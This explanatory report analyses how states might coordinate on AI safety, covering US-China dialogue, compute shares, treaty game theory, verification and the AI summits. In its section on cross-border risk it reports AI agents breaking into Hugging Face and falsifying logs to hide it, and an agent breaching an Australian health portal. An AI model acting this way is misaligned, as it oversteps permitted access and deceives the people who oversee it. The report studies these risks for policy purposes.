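# Bilateral, small-group and secret coordination between states on AI safety

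## Which states matter for AI safety, and the forms their cooperation can take

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, deliberate misuse or loss of human control. A government can do some of this alone by setting rules for companies on its own territory. The rest depends on other governments, because a system built in one country can do damage in another. States have therefore tried to coordinate, but by the end of 2026 they had gained little from agreements open to all states.

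The United States and China had meanwhile begun to deal with each other directly. In late September 2026 President Donald Trump received China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington, and the White House then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning of serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, though most researchers use the word only for AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Earlier the same week Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. According to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*, the leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures, and neither the United States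 nor China had signed their appeal. Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" at a Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*).

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States supports international dialogue on new technologies but does not want it to lead to a global regulator (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). That position leaves considerable room for other kinds of arrangements.

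### Three dimensions of cooperation

An agreement can be small, informal or secret without having the other two properties, though discussions of these other arrangements often treat the three as one.

Forms of cooperation differ most visibly in the number of parties. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition of multilateralism as coordination among three or more states under general principles of conduct. Three states are few, though, and for AI safety it matters more which states may join. From here on, a *multilateral* agreement is one open in principle to all states, or to all the states of a region or organisation. A *plurilateral* agreement, sometimes called "minilateral", is among a limited group of states that choose to take part, and a *bilateral* agreement has two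 parties.

Agreements also differ in how binding they are. A treaty creates legal obligations, and most governments need their parliament's consent before they can ratify one. An *informal agreement* between governments has no legal force and needs no ratification. Lawyers call treaties hard law and informal agreements soft law. Legal force is not the same as effect, since most treaties let a member leave after giving notice, and governments sometimes keep purely political promises for decades.

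The remaining dimension is publicity. Governments can hide the talks, the result or both. A *back-channel*, meaning confidential contact that bypasses the official negotiators, may well lead to a public treaty.

The combinations that matter most look like this, with nuclear and wartime diplomacy filling the places where AI has no known case:

| Parties | Legally binding? | Public? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
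| Many | Yes | Yes | The Council of Europe's convention on AI (2024) |
| Many | No | Yes | The UN General Assembly's resolution on AI and sustainable development (2024) |
| A few | No | Yes | The declarations of Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains (from 2025) |
| A few | Yes | No | The Treaty of London between Italy, Britain, France and Russia (1915) |
| A few | No | Not at first | The London meetings of nuclear exporting states (from 1975) |
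| Two | Yes | Yes | The US-Soviet treaty limiting missile defences (1972) |
| Two | No | Yes | The US-China understanding on AI and nuclear command (2024) |
| Two | No | No | President Kennedy's assurance to Moscow that US missiles would leave Turkey (1962) |

A secret agreement between states can still be a formal one. Italy signed the Treaty of London, promising to enter the First World War in return for territory, and the public saw the text only after the Bolsheviks published it in 1917. Pax Silica is a small group that works openly, through summits and declarations, but its purpose is not safety. AI-capable states can also form such groups to speed up the technology. At Pax Silica's June 2026 meeting, the US official Jacob Helberg presented a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" and told governments not to approach AI mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance*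 (2026).

Washington and Beijing have so far kept to informal cooperation. The understanding they reached in Peru in 2024 was public, but their officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that even the September summit produced no formal AI agreement.

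Some contact between states falls short of an agreement. The "Track 1.5" dialogue between China and the United States, which met in Beijing in August 2026, brings together officials, think tanks and business people. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) places it between formal diplomacy and unofficial exchange. Arrangements can also change category over time. For example, three nuclear powers negotiated the 1963 test ban among themselves and then opened it to all states.

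### The AI-capable states

If a few states are to achieve what would otherwise take many, it matters which states they are. A state is *AI-capable* if its companies or agencies can train advanced AI systems, or if it controls an input that training requires.

Training an advanced system takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so the best rough measure of the first kind of capability is a country's share of the world's AI computing capacity, or "compute". *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, combines customs records with figures on domestic chip production. It estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

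Electric power provides another check. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity for 2024, of which the United States had 9.2, or 67%. Based on the expansion plans that companies have disclosed, the US share would rise to 73% in 2030, with China second at 2.5 gigawatts out of 48.5 and Britain third at 1.4. The Chinese figure is almost certainly too low, because Chinese operators publish little. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound and leave China out of their chart of planned clusters.

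One Chinese source ranks China ahead of the United States. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reports that a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, credits China with 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States with 31%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the trade data, and the most likely explanation is that the institute counts a much wider range of hardware. The dispute matters less than it seems for deciding which states need to be included, because the two countries together hold 70% of the total on the Chinese figures and 82% on Epoch AI's.

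Smuggling and overseas rental also obscure how much computing power China can use. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the median is about 4% of the total and the top of the range is less than a tenth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can reach it through the cloud. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 was in data centres abroad, which means that the trade figures count some of China's compute under "the rest of the world".

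The second kind of capability belongs to states that train few advanced systems themselves but make something the leaders need:

- **Taiwan.** A single company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. It also does much of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory.
- **South Korea.** SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks as a critical component alongside TSMC's wafers and packaging. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.
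- **The Netherlands.** ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Export restrictions keep the most advanced machines out of China.
- **Japan.** Its companies supply a large part of the silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and production equipment that chip factories use.

China has similar leverage. It limits the supply of rare earth minerals to the United States much as the United States limits the supply of chips to China, according to Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*.

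A state is AI-capable if its government controls part of the AI supply chain; having a factory or head office in the country is not enough. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records separately where firms have their headquarters and where they produce. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the chain, only one of which involves work in Switzerland, while Vietnamese firms hold one position and Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link shows that the government is in control. The Dutch government qualifies because ASML needs its licence to export. Taiwan may hold the most important single input, but most governments do not recognise it as a state and it has no seat at the United Nations, so a treaty negotiated there would have to leave it out. An informal arrangement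 among a few governments has more freedom to include it.

### Why the risks cross borders

Kratsios proposed an alternative to international rules at the Security Council, in which American legislators regulate AI for Americans and other governments do the same for their own people. The incidents of 2026 suggest that one country's AI systems can harm other countries too, which weakens the case for dividing the work this way. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise with OpenAI's models, and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australian law could not control how an American company trained or contained that agent beforehand.

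Accidents can also spread because banks, hospitals and power grids in many countries rely on the same handful of AI providers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simultaneous failure at several of these providers could bring down systems around the world. This has not happened, but the scenario does not depend on unusual assumptions about what AI can do.

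Protection against misuse is limited by the AI-capable state with the weakest safeguards. If a small group could use an AI system to help design a pathogen, as Wilkinson and colleagues fear, the disease would spread beyond the country whose company built the system, including to states with strict rules.

Loss of control, where a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it, is the most disputed of these risks and the only one that no border would contain. At least some officials take the broader worry about powerful systems seriously. In the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Officials in both Beijing and Washington were alarmed, and the Los Angeles Times' sources said this was why the two governments returned to the idea of an emergency channel.

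Competitive pressure makes all of this worse. A government that slows its companies down for the sake of safety loses revenue and perhaps military strength, and it is still exposed to whatever its rival builds in a hurry. Trump said at the United Nations that whoever wins the technology "wins". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In that position, neither side is very willing to show restraint on its own.

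### What private companies hold

Governments owned the nuclear weapons they negotiated over, but they mostly do not own the AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The companies that own the chips are not always the ones that develop the most advanced models. Epoch AI finds that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing fast, but that the leading developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute. An agreement that bound only those developers would therefore leave out most of the hardware.

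The companies also hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, Wilkinson and colleagues note. This affects even the most modest kind of cooperation, because neither Washington nor Beijing can warn the other of an incident it hasn't heard about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

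Even so, companies do not replace governments. Natorski, who followed AI debates at the UN and elsewhere until mid-2025, finds that companies and civil society take part widely, but states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text says and how to carry it out. States can also redirect private hardware. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that rents more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's analysts call the rule a landmark but doubt that the department will enforce it. The legal power exists, but it is unclear whether a government will use it against its own industry because of a promise to a rival.

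Wilkinson and colleagues are pessimistic about this. They argue that the United States has no reason to bind its companies by international agreement when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would open its models and training methods to outsiders. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis. If they are right about the two largest powers, an agreement open to all states must either require very little or lose the members it most needs. How far does states' willingness to join determine what an agreement can require of them? And where the wider effort has stalled, can two states or a small group achieve what it was meant to?

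## How the willingness to join limits what an agreement can demand

No authority can compel a state to sign a treaty or, in most cases, to stay in it. An agreement between states therefore lasts only if it is *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analyzes how this condition affects treaties on shared resources, where every country wants the others to cut back but would rather not do so itself.

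AI safety is partly like this, since a state that slows down its own companies bears the loss while some of the protection goes to everybody else. But some AI dangers have a different structure, and which states an agreement needs depends largely on that structure.

### Ten states, four members

In a simplified version of Barrett's reasoning, ten identical states can each restrain some harmful activity. A state that does so loses 3.5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state acting alone would lose 3.5 and gain only 1, so without an agreement no state restrains the activity and each gets 0. If all ten restrained it, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

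The table shows what happens at different sizes. The last column assumes that when one member leaves, the rest do whatever is then best for them.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (none) | 9 |

Four is the smallest group whose members gain anything, since each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. It is also stable. If one member leaves, the other three would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so they stop, and the state that left gets nothing. In a group of five, one member can leave and get 4 instead of 1.5, because the remaining four still gain by carrying on. Full cooperation fails for the same reason, since a state that leaves gets 9 instead of 6.5.

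So the agreement stops at four members. It produces a total gain of 26 across all ten states (0.5 for each of the four members and 4 for each of the six outsiders), while full cooperation would produce 65. The size of the stable group depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, not on the number of states. In a world of 190 such states, four would still sign, and they would achieve about 2% of the possible gain.

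Lowering the cost of restraint increases the possible gain but can reduce the share of it that states secure. If restraint costs 8.5, nine states join and secure 90% of the possible gain, but that gain is only 15. If it costs 1.5, the possible gain rises to 85, but only two states join, and they secure 20% of it. Economists call this the paradox of cooperation, in which stable agreements achieve little just when cooperation would matter most (Finus and McGinty 2015). *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) traces it to punishment: when the gains are large, only stiff penalties deter free riding, but such penalties usually hurt the states that impose them, so nobody believes the threat.

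The example leaves out two things that could make cooperation easier. One is that states deal with each other repeatedly. A standard result in game theory is that patient players can sustain almost any bargain by threatening to stop cooperating if someone cheats. Barrett objects that states renegotiate. After a violation, the injured parties are often better off forgiving it than carrying out a threat that hurts them too, and a potential cheat knows this. Full cooperation can survive renegotiation between two players, but may not with three or more. This is an argument for bilateral agreements, and trade disputes illustrate it. When the United States kept illegal steel tariffs in place in 2003, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, and the United States withdrew its tariffs before the European ones took effect. *Climate treaties and the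 imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) notes that trade retaliation can be aimed at a single country. But a state that responds to a rival's unsafe AI project by dropping its own safeguards adds to a danger it also faces.

The model also leaves out differences between states. Finus and McGinty show that differences in costs and benefits can help an agreement, contrary to much of the earlier literature. Suppose one of the ten states values each act of restraint at 3 instead of 1. If it pays a second state 2.6 to restrain, the second state gains 0.1 and the payer gains 0.4. Barrett is more sceptical about payments. In his account of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, payments mostly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their emissions with the problem of getting them to pay poor countries to cut theirs.

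### What a minimum participation clause can do

Many treaties contain a *minimum participation clause*, a rule that the agreement takes effect only once a stated number or set of states has joined. In the ten-state example, a state that restrains itself when only two others do so loses 0.5. If the clause sets the minimum at four, a state can sign early and lose nothing, because it doesn't have to restrain itself until the fourth state joins. The clause doesn't determine which four states will sign, and every state would rather stay out and gain 4 than join and gain 0.5.

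A clause set at ten can bring in all ten states only if each believes the other nine would abandon the agreement without it. Each state then gets 6.5 if it signs and 0 if it refuses, so all ten should sign. But if nine have signed and one holds out, the nine could each gain 5.5 by dropping the clause and going ahead, and the holdout would get 9. A state that expects this does better by refusing. A clause set at four is credible because three states would be better off abandoning the agreement. Above four, the clause works only if the signatories are willing to give up a gain. It also governs only entry, so a state that joins to bring the treaty into force may still leave the following year.

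The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, ran into a related difficulty. It could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States announced that it would stay out, most of the other industrialised states had to ratify for the treaty to take effect. Canada and Japan, worried that industry would move to countries without limits, demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and soils as a condition of ratifying, and they got it. Barrett notes that this raised participation but reduced what the treaty achieved.

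A clause can also name the states whose ratification it requires. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states with nuclear reactors, all of which must ratify. Several have not, including the United States and China, so the treaty has never taken effect. Naming states gives each of them a veto. This is a serious drawback if the agreement would have worked nearly as well without some of them, but much less of one if a single absent state would defeat the purpose anyway.

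### Dangers that one capable state can cause

In the ten-state example, each act of restraint adds a little to the total benefit. Suppose instead that only three of the ten states can build a dangerous AI system, and that one such system would harm everybody if it escaped control. As before, a state that holds back loses 3.5. Every state gains 10 if all three hold back, and nothing if any of them goes ahead.

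If all three capable states join the agreement, each gets 6.5. A state that leaves gets 0, because leaving exposes it to the danger again, so none has a reason to leave. The seven states that cannot build the system get the full 10 without signing, and their absence does no harm. A clause requiring all three capable states to join is also credible, because two of them would gain nothing by going ahead without the third.

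But there is a second stable outcome, in which no state holds back, because a state that does so while another builds loses 3.5 and gains nothing. The problem is then mistrust rather than free riding. Each government must be confident enough in the others to hold back first, and one capable holdout can undo the effort.

That confidence is harder to reach when nobody knows where the danger begins. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on experiments in which groups had to contribute enough to a common fund to avert a simulated climate disaster. When players were uncertain where the catastrophic threshold lay or what crossing it would do, cooperation collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes. Mengesha sees the same problem in AI, where developers and governments disagree about which capabilities are too dangerous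 and cannot tell how others would respond to a warning.

Most AI risks probably fall between the two cases. If three builders each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is about 27%. If two stop and the third continues, the chance falls to 10%, so more than half the danger is gone but some remains. The third builder may become more careful once it has no one to race against, or it may use the opening to pull ahead.

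Which states an agreement should include depends on the kind of danger. If the danger adds up across countries, as with emissions, a treaty should include as many large contributors as it can hold. If any capable state can cause the danger alone, the agreement needs all the capable states but does not need the rest. Since the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, a two-party agreement would cover most of the immediate problem, but the list of capable states will grow as training becomes cheaper. States that control chips or chip-making machines, or that host data centres for foreign customers, therefore matter even if they never train an advanced system, because they can slow that growth.

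Leaving the others out causes political problems. Barrett recalls that when Britain took climate change to the UN Security Council, where fifteen states sit and five hold vetoes, many governments without a seat were angry. They argued that the subject belonged in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. The debate ended without a resolution or even a statement. States outside an AI agreement would bear the consequences if it failed, and some of them could later become capable themselves.

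### Breadth against depth

States can also attract wide participation by asking for less. Barrett describes treaties that every affected country signs but that still suffer from free riding, because the members agreed only to obligations light enough that nobody minds keeping them. Such an agreement is broad but shallow. An agreement's *depth* is how much it changes what its members would otherwise have done.

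High compliance can hide how little a treaty requires. By the 1990s a group of international lawyers and political scientists had found that states keep most of their treaty commitments, and that punishment has little to do with it. They concluded that cooperation needs good management (clear texts, technical help, ways to settle disputes) more than enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She finds about as few mistakes in its concerts as in those of a rival district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestra has probably just switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect someone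 to break.

Their model of two states lowering tariffs quantifies the connection. Both start with tariffs of 100%, and each is tempted to cheat on any agreed cut. To deter cheating on a cut of 5%, the injured state must be ready to suspend cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from keeping the agreement. Even the threat to end cooperation permanently supports a cut of only about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern holds for any agreement in which cheating becomes more profitable as the terms get stricter.

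Arms control offers some support. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze launchers for land-based missiles when the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those under construction. Its successor in 1979 required some launchers to be removed but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues acknowledge deeper agreements that had no strong means of punishment, such as the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe. They doubt that these are good counterexamples, because the Soviet system was collapsing and Moscow might have cut its forces anyway. The doubt is reasonable, but it makes their thesis harder to test, since almost any deep agreement comes with some political change that could explain it.

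The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for exceeding an emissions limit was an ineffective deterrent because countries could avoid it. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country also had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could insist on a looser one to offset the penalty. Canada ratified the treaty, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target.

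In a later paper, from 1998, the same three political scientists turned from enforcement to membership and argued that organisations which start small tend to become deeper than those which start large. This would favour beginning with a few committed states. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that the conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that every member must adopt the same policy, so each reluctant member weakens the terms for everyone. He illustrates this with eleven states ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. If all eleven join and decide by majority, they adopt the sixth state's preferred level. If only the five most willing join, they adopt the third state's preferred level, which is much stricter.

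The trade-off disappears if members can have different obligations. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a list of members and a separate obligation for each. A reluctant state can then make a small commitment without weakening anyone else's, so excluding it would only lose its contribution. Real treaties often work this way. Kyoto gave each industrialised country its own limit. The Montreal Protocol began in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals.

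Gilligan's result depends on a rule in his bargaining game that a proposal fails if any invited state rejects it, after which the states bargain again. This rule amounts to a minimum participation clause covering every invited state, so it removes the temptation in Barrett's example to stay out while the others proceed. Differing obligations solve the problem of unequal willingness, but they don't by themselves solve free riding.

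Other research supports Gilligan's suspicion that the trade-off is not universal. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the idea of a trade-off too simple and probably misleading, because depth has several dimensions and the specificity of a treaty's obligations is only one of them. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups settle for shallower terms when they first negotiate a trade agreement, because their members want different things, but expect no such effect in follow-up agreements.

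Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* argues that a single text offered to every state gives some of them more inducement than they need, while separate bilateral deals fit each state better but require more negotiation. Ten states would need 45 bilateral agreements to cover every pair, but three states would need only three, so the extra negotiation is a weak objection to bilateral deals on AI as long as few states are capable in the field.

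Gilligan's solution works for many of the supporting commitments in an AI agreement, because these do not need to match. Chip-making states could agree to track exports, states with data centres could agree to check their customers, and everyone else could promise to report incidents. The solution works badly for restrictions on building dangerous AI. If the danger is a system that any capable state could build, letting one of those states build it on easier terms defeats the agreement. The capable states therefore need rules of equal effect, and the least willing of them still limits how strict those rules can be.

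### When inspection exposes too much

Even capable states that want the same rules need to know whether the others are keeping them. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the great powers signed in 1922, was unusually deep, and several of its parties broke it. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth. According to the historian Robert Kaufman, cited by Downs and colleagues, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

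The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the need for close inspection often makes agreement impossible. An inspector has to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but the same access may show a rival where that state's forces are, how they work and how to defeat them. For any given weapon, there is a minimum of openness that would reassure the other side and a maximum that the inspected state can safely allow. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two sides cannot reach a deal, even when both would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, whose government had reason to fear that weapons inspections would help its enemies attack it.

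This trade-off affects what agreements contain as well as whether they exist. The superpowers could count missile silos from satellites without learning much else, so their 1970s agreements limited launchers. The 1972 agreement did little to restrict improvements to the missiles themselves, which would have been far more intrusive to check.

AI makes the problem harder in one respect. An inspector who examines a warhead may learn its design but does not acquire the weapon, whereas an advanced AI system is a file, and anyone who copies the file has the system. Its training methods are nearly as valuable, and an inspector might need to see some of them to judge whether a training run broke the rules. AI may be easier to inspect in other respects, because large data centres are hard to hide and disclosing their existence gives away little. But a data centre looks much the same whether its chips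 are being used to train a forbidden system or to answer customers' questions, so researchers are trying to design checks that would prove how chips have been used without revealing the work itself.

### Would two rivals keep an agreement?

Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss one such design in *Part III*, the last of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". These would be tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips, able to prove what the chips had done or to block forbidden uses. In an appendix, Aarne and Petrie ask whether two rival powers that had adopted such a system would have reason to stick to it.

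In the model, each side can either comply or cheat in secret. Once one side detects cheating, the agreement collapses and an unrestricted race begins. Complying while the other side complies is worth 1. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe that harms both sides is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the chance that whoever cheats first would win an otherwise survivable race, then cheating is worth *W* × (1 − *p*) × *q*. The agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1.

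Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo and that the first to cheat has a 75% chance (*q*) of winning. Without any risk of catastrophe, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, compared with 1 for the status quo. Cheating becomes worse than the status quo once the risk of catastrophe (*p*) exceeds 1 − 1/1.125, or about 11%. This is consistent with the appendix, where Aarne and Petrie fix *p* at 10% and find that the agreement holds if *q* is below 74%.

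The paper wrongly states that if *p* is greater than 1/*W*, cooperation is stable whatever the cheat's chance of winning. The threshold from its own inequality is 1 − 1/*W*. The two thresholds are equal when *W* is 2, but when winning is worth 4, the printed rule requires a chance of catastrophe above 25% and the correct rule requires one above 75%. The 74% figure does not depend on this mistake.

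Varying the inputs shows how much rests on them. Each entry in the table is the chance of catastrophe above which cheating stops paying.

| Value of winning | *q* = 50% | *q* = 75% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Cheating never pays | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% | 63% |
| 5 | 60% | 73% | 78% |

Aarne and Petrie justify valuing winning at 1.5 as a middle course. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put the value somewhere between 2 and 10, and a state content with what it has would put it near 1. For the chance of catastrophe, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and they assume the chance would be higher in an unrestrained race. Both choices are defensible, but the two governments' willingness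 to join depends on what their leaders believe. The bottom rows of the table apply to a president who thinks the winner takes everything.

The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie concede is unrealistic. If defeat is worth half as much as the status quo, the threshold in the main example rises from 11% to 20%, because a state that tries to win and fails loses less. They also note that a state with a very large lead could use some of it to improve safety, so its risk of catastrophe would fall as its chance of winning rose. This too makes cheating more attractive than the formula implies.

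Fear of the other side matters as much as ambition. With a 20% chance of catastrophe and the other inputs unchanged, complying is worth 1 if the rival also complies, cheating first is worth 0.9, and abandoning the agreement second is worth 0.3. A government that is sure its rival will comply will therefore comply too. But if it believes that cheating now would put it first, it will cheat once it thinks the chance that its rival is about to cheat is above about 14%. The model has only two players, and a third capable state would give each of them another rival to suspect.

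Many advocates of racing describe a bleaker situation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the advocates' view as a table in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field.) With these payoffs, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so only the threat of future punishment could sustain restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view, arguing that racing itself raises the risk of war, misuse and loss of control, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. If they are right, the game is more like Aarne and Petrie's, where both sides prefer restraint as long as they trust each other to keep to it.

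Joining an agreement is harder than staying in one because one side starts ahead. If the leader believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it will want to join only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. The side that is behind can offer concessions. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, these would need to add at least about 8% to the value of the leader's present position.

Each government's own estimates have to satisfy the condition. If winning is worth 1.5 and the first to cheat has a 75% chance of winning, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% would keep the agreement, but one that puts it at 5% would not. The second government would have to more than double its estimate before compliance made sense. Faster detection could make compliance worthwhile even at the 5% estimate, if it cut the cheater's chance of winning from 75% to just under 70%.

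## Agreements open to many: the AI summits, the United Nations and the Council of Europe treaty

If states join only agreements that require little change from them, the AI agreements with the most signatures should be the least demanding. Governments have produced enough texts since 2023 to check this. Most came from a series of AI summits that began in Britain. The others came from the United Nations, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union) and a parallel set of meetings on military AI.

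### Four summits

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited a limited group of governments. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined a year later. These governments agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and that they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised only to identify the risks they shared, gather evidence and write safety policies at home, which they accepted might differ, and none had to change its laws. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they watched for dangerous capabilities.

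A smaller group met on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that leaders of ten countries (not including China) and the EU, and executives from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, a general text on safety, innovation and inclusion, in May 2024. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more substantial statement. Both texts appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples were a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group make or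 use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the following summit in France. No other summit text comes as close to a safety commitment with a deadline. The United States and the United Kingdom signed the ministers' statement. The Independent reported that China had taken part in the talks but did not sign it.

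The Paris statement of February 2025 did not include the thresholds. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories address trust and safety in one short paragraph, where they commend the earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise further work on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. Most of the rest concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. That version lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64 signatories.

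China signed in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. A British government spokesperson complained that the text offered too little that was practical on global governance. The US vice-president, JD Vance, objected to the overall direction, telling the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry.

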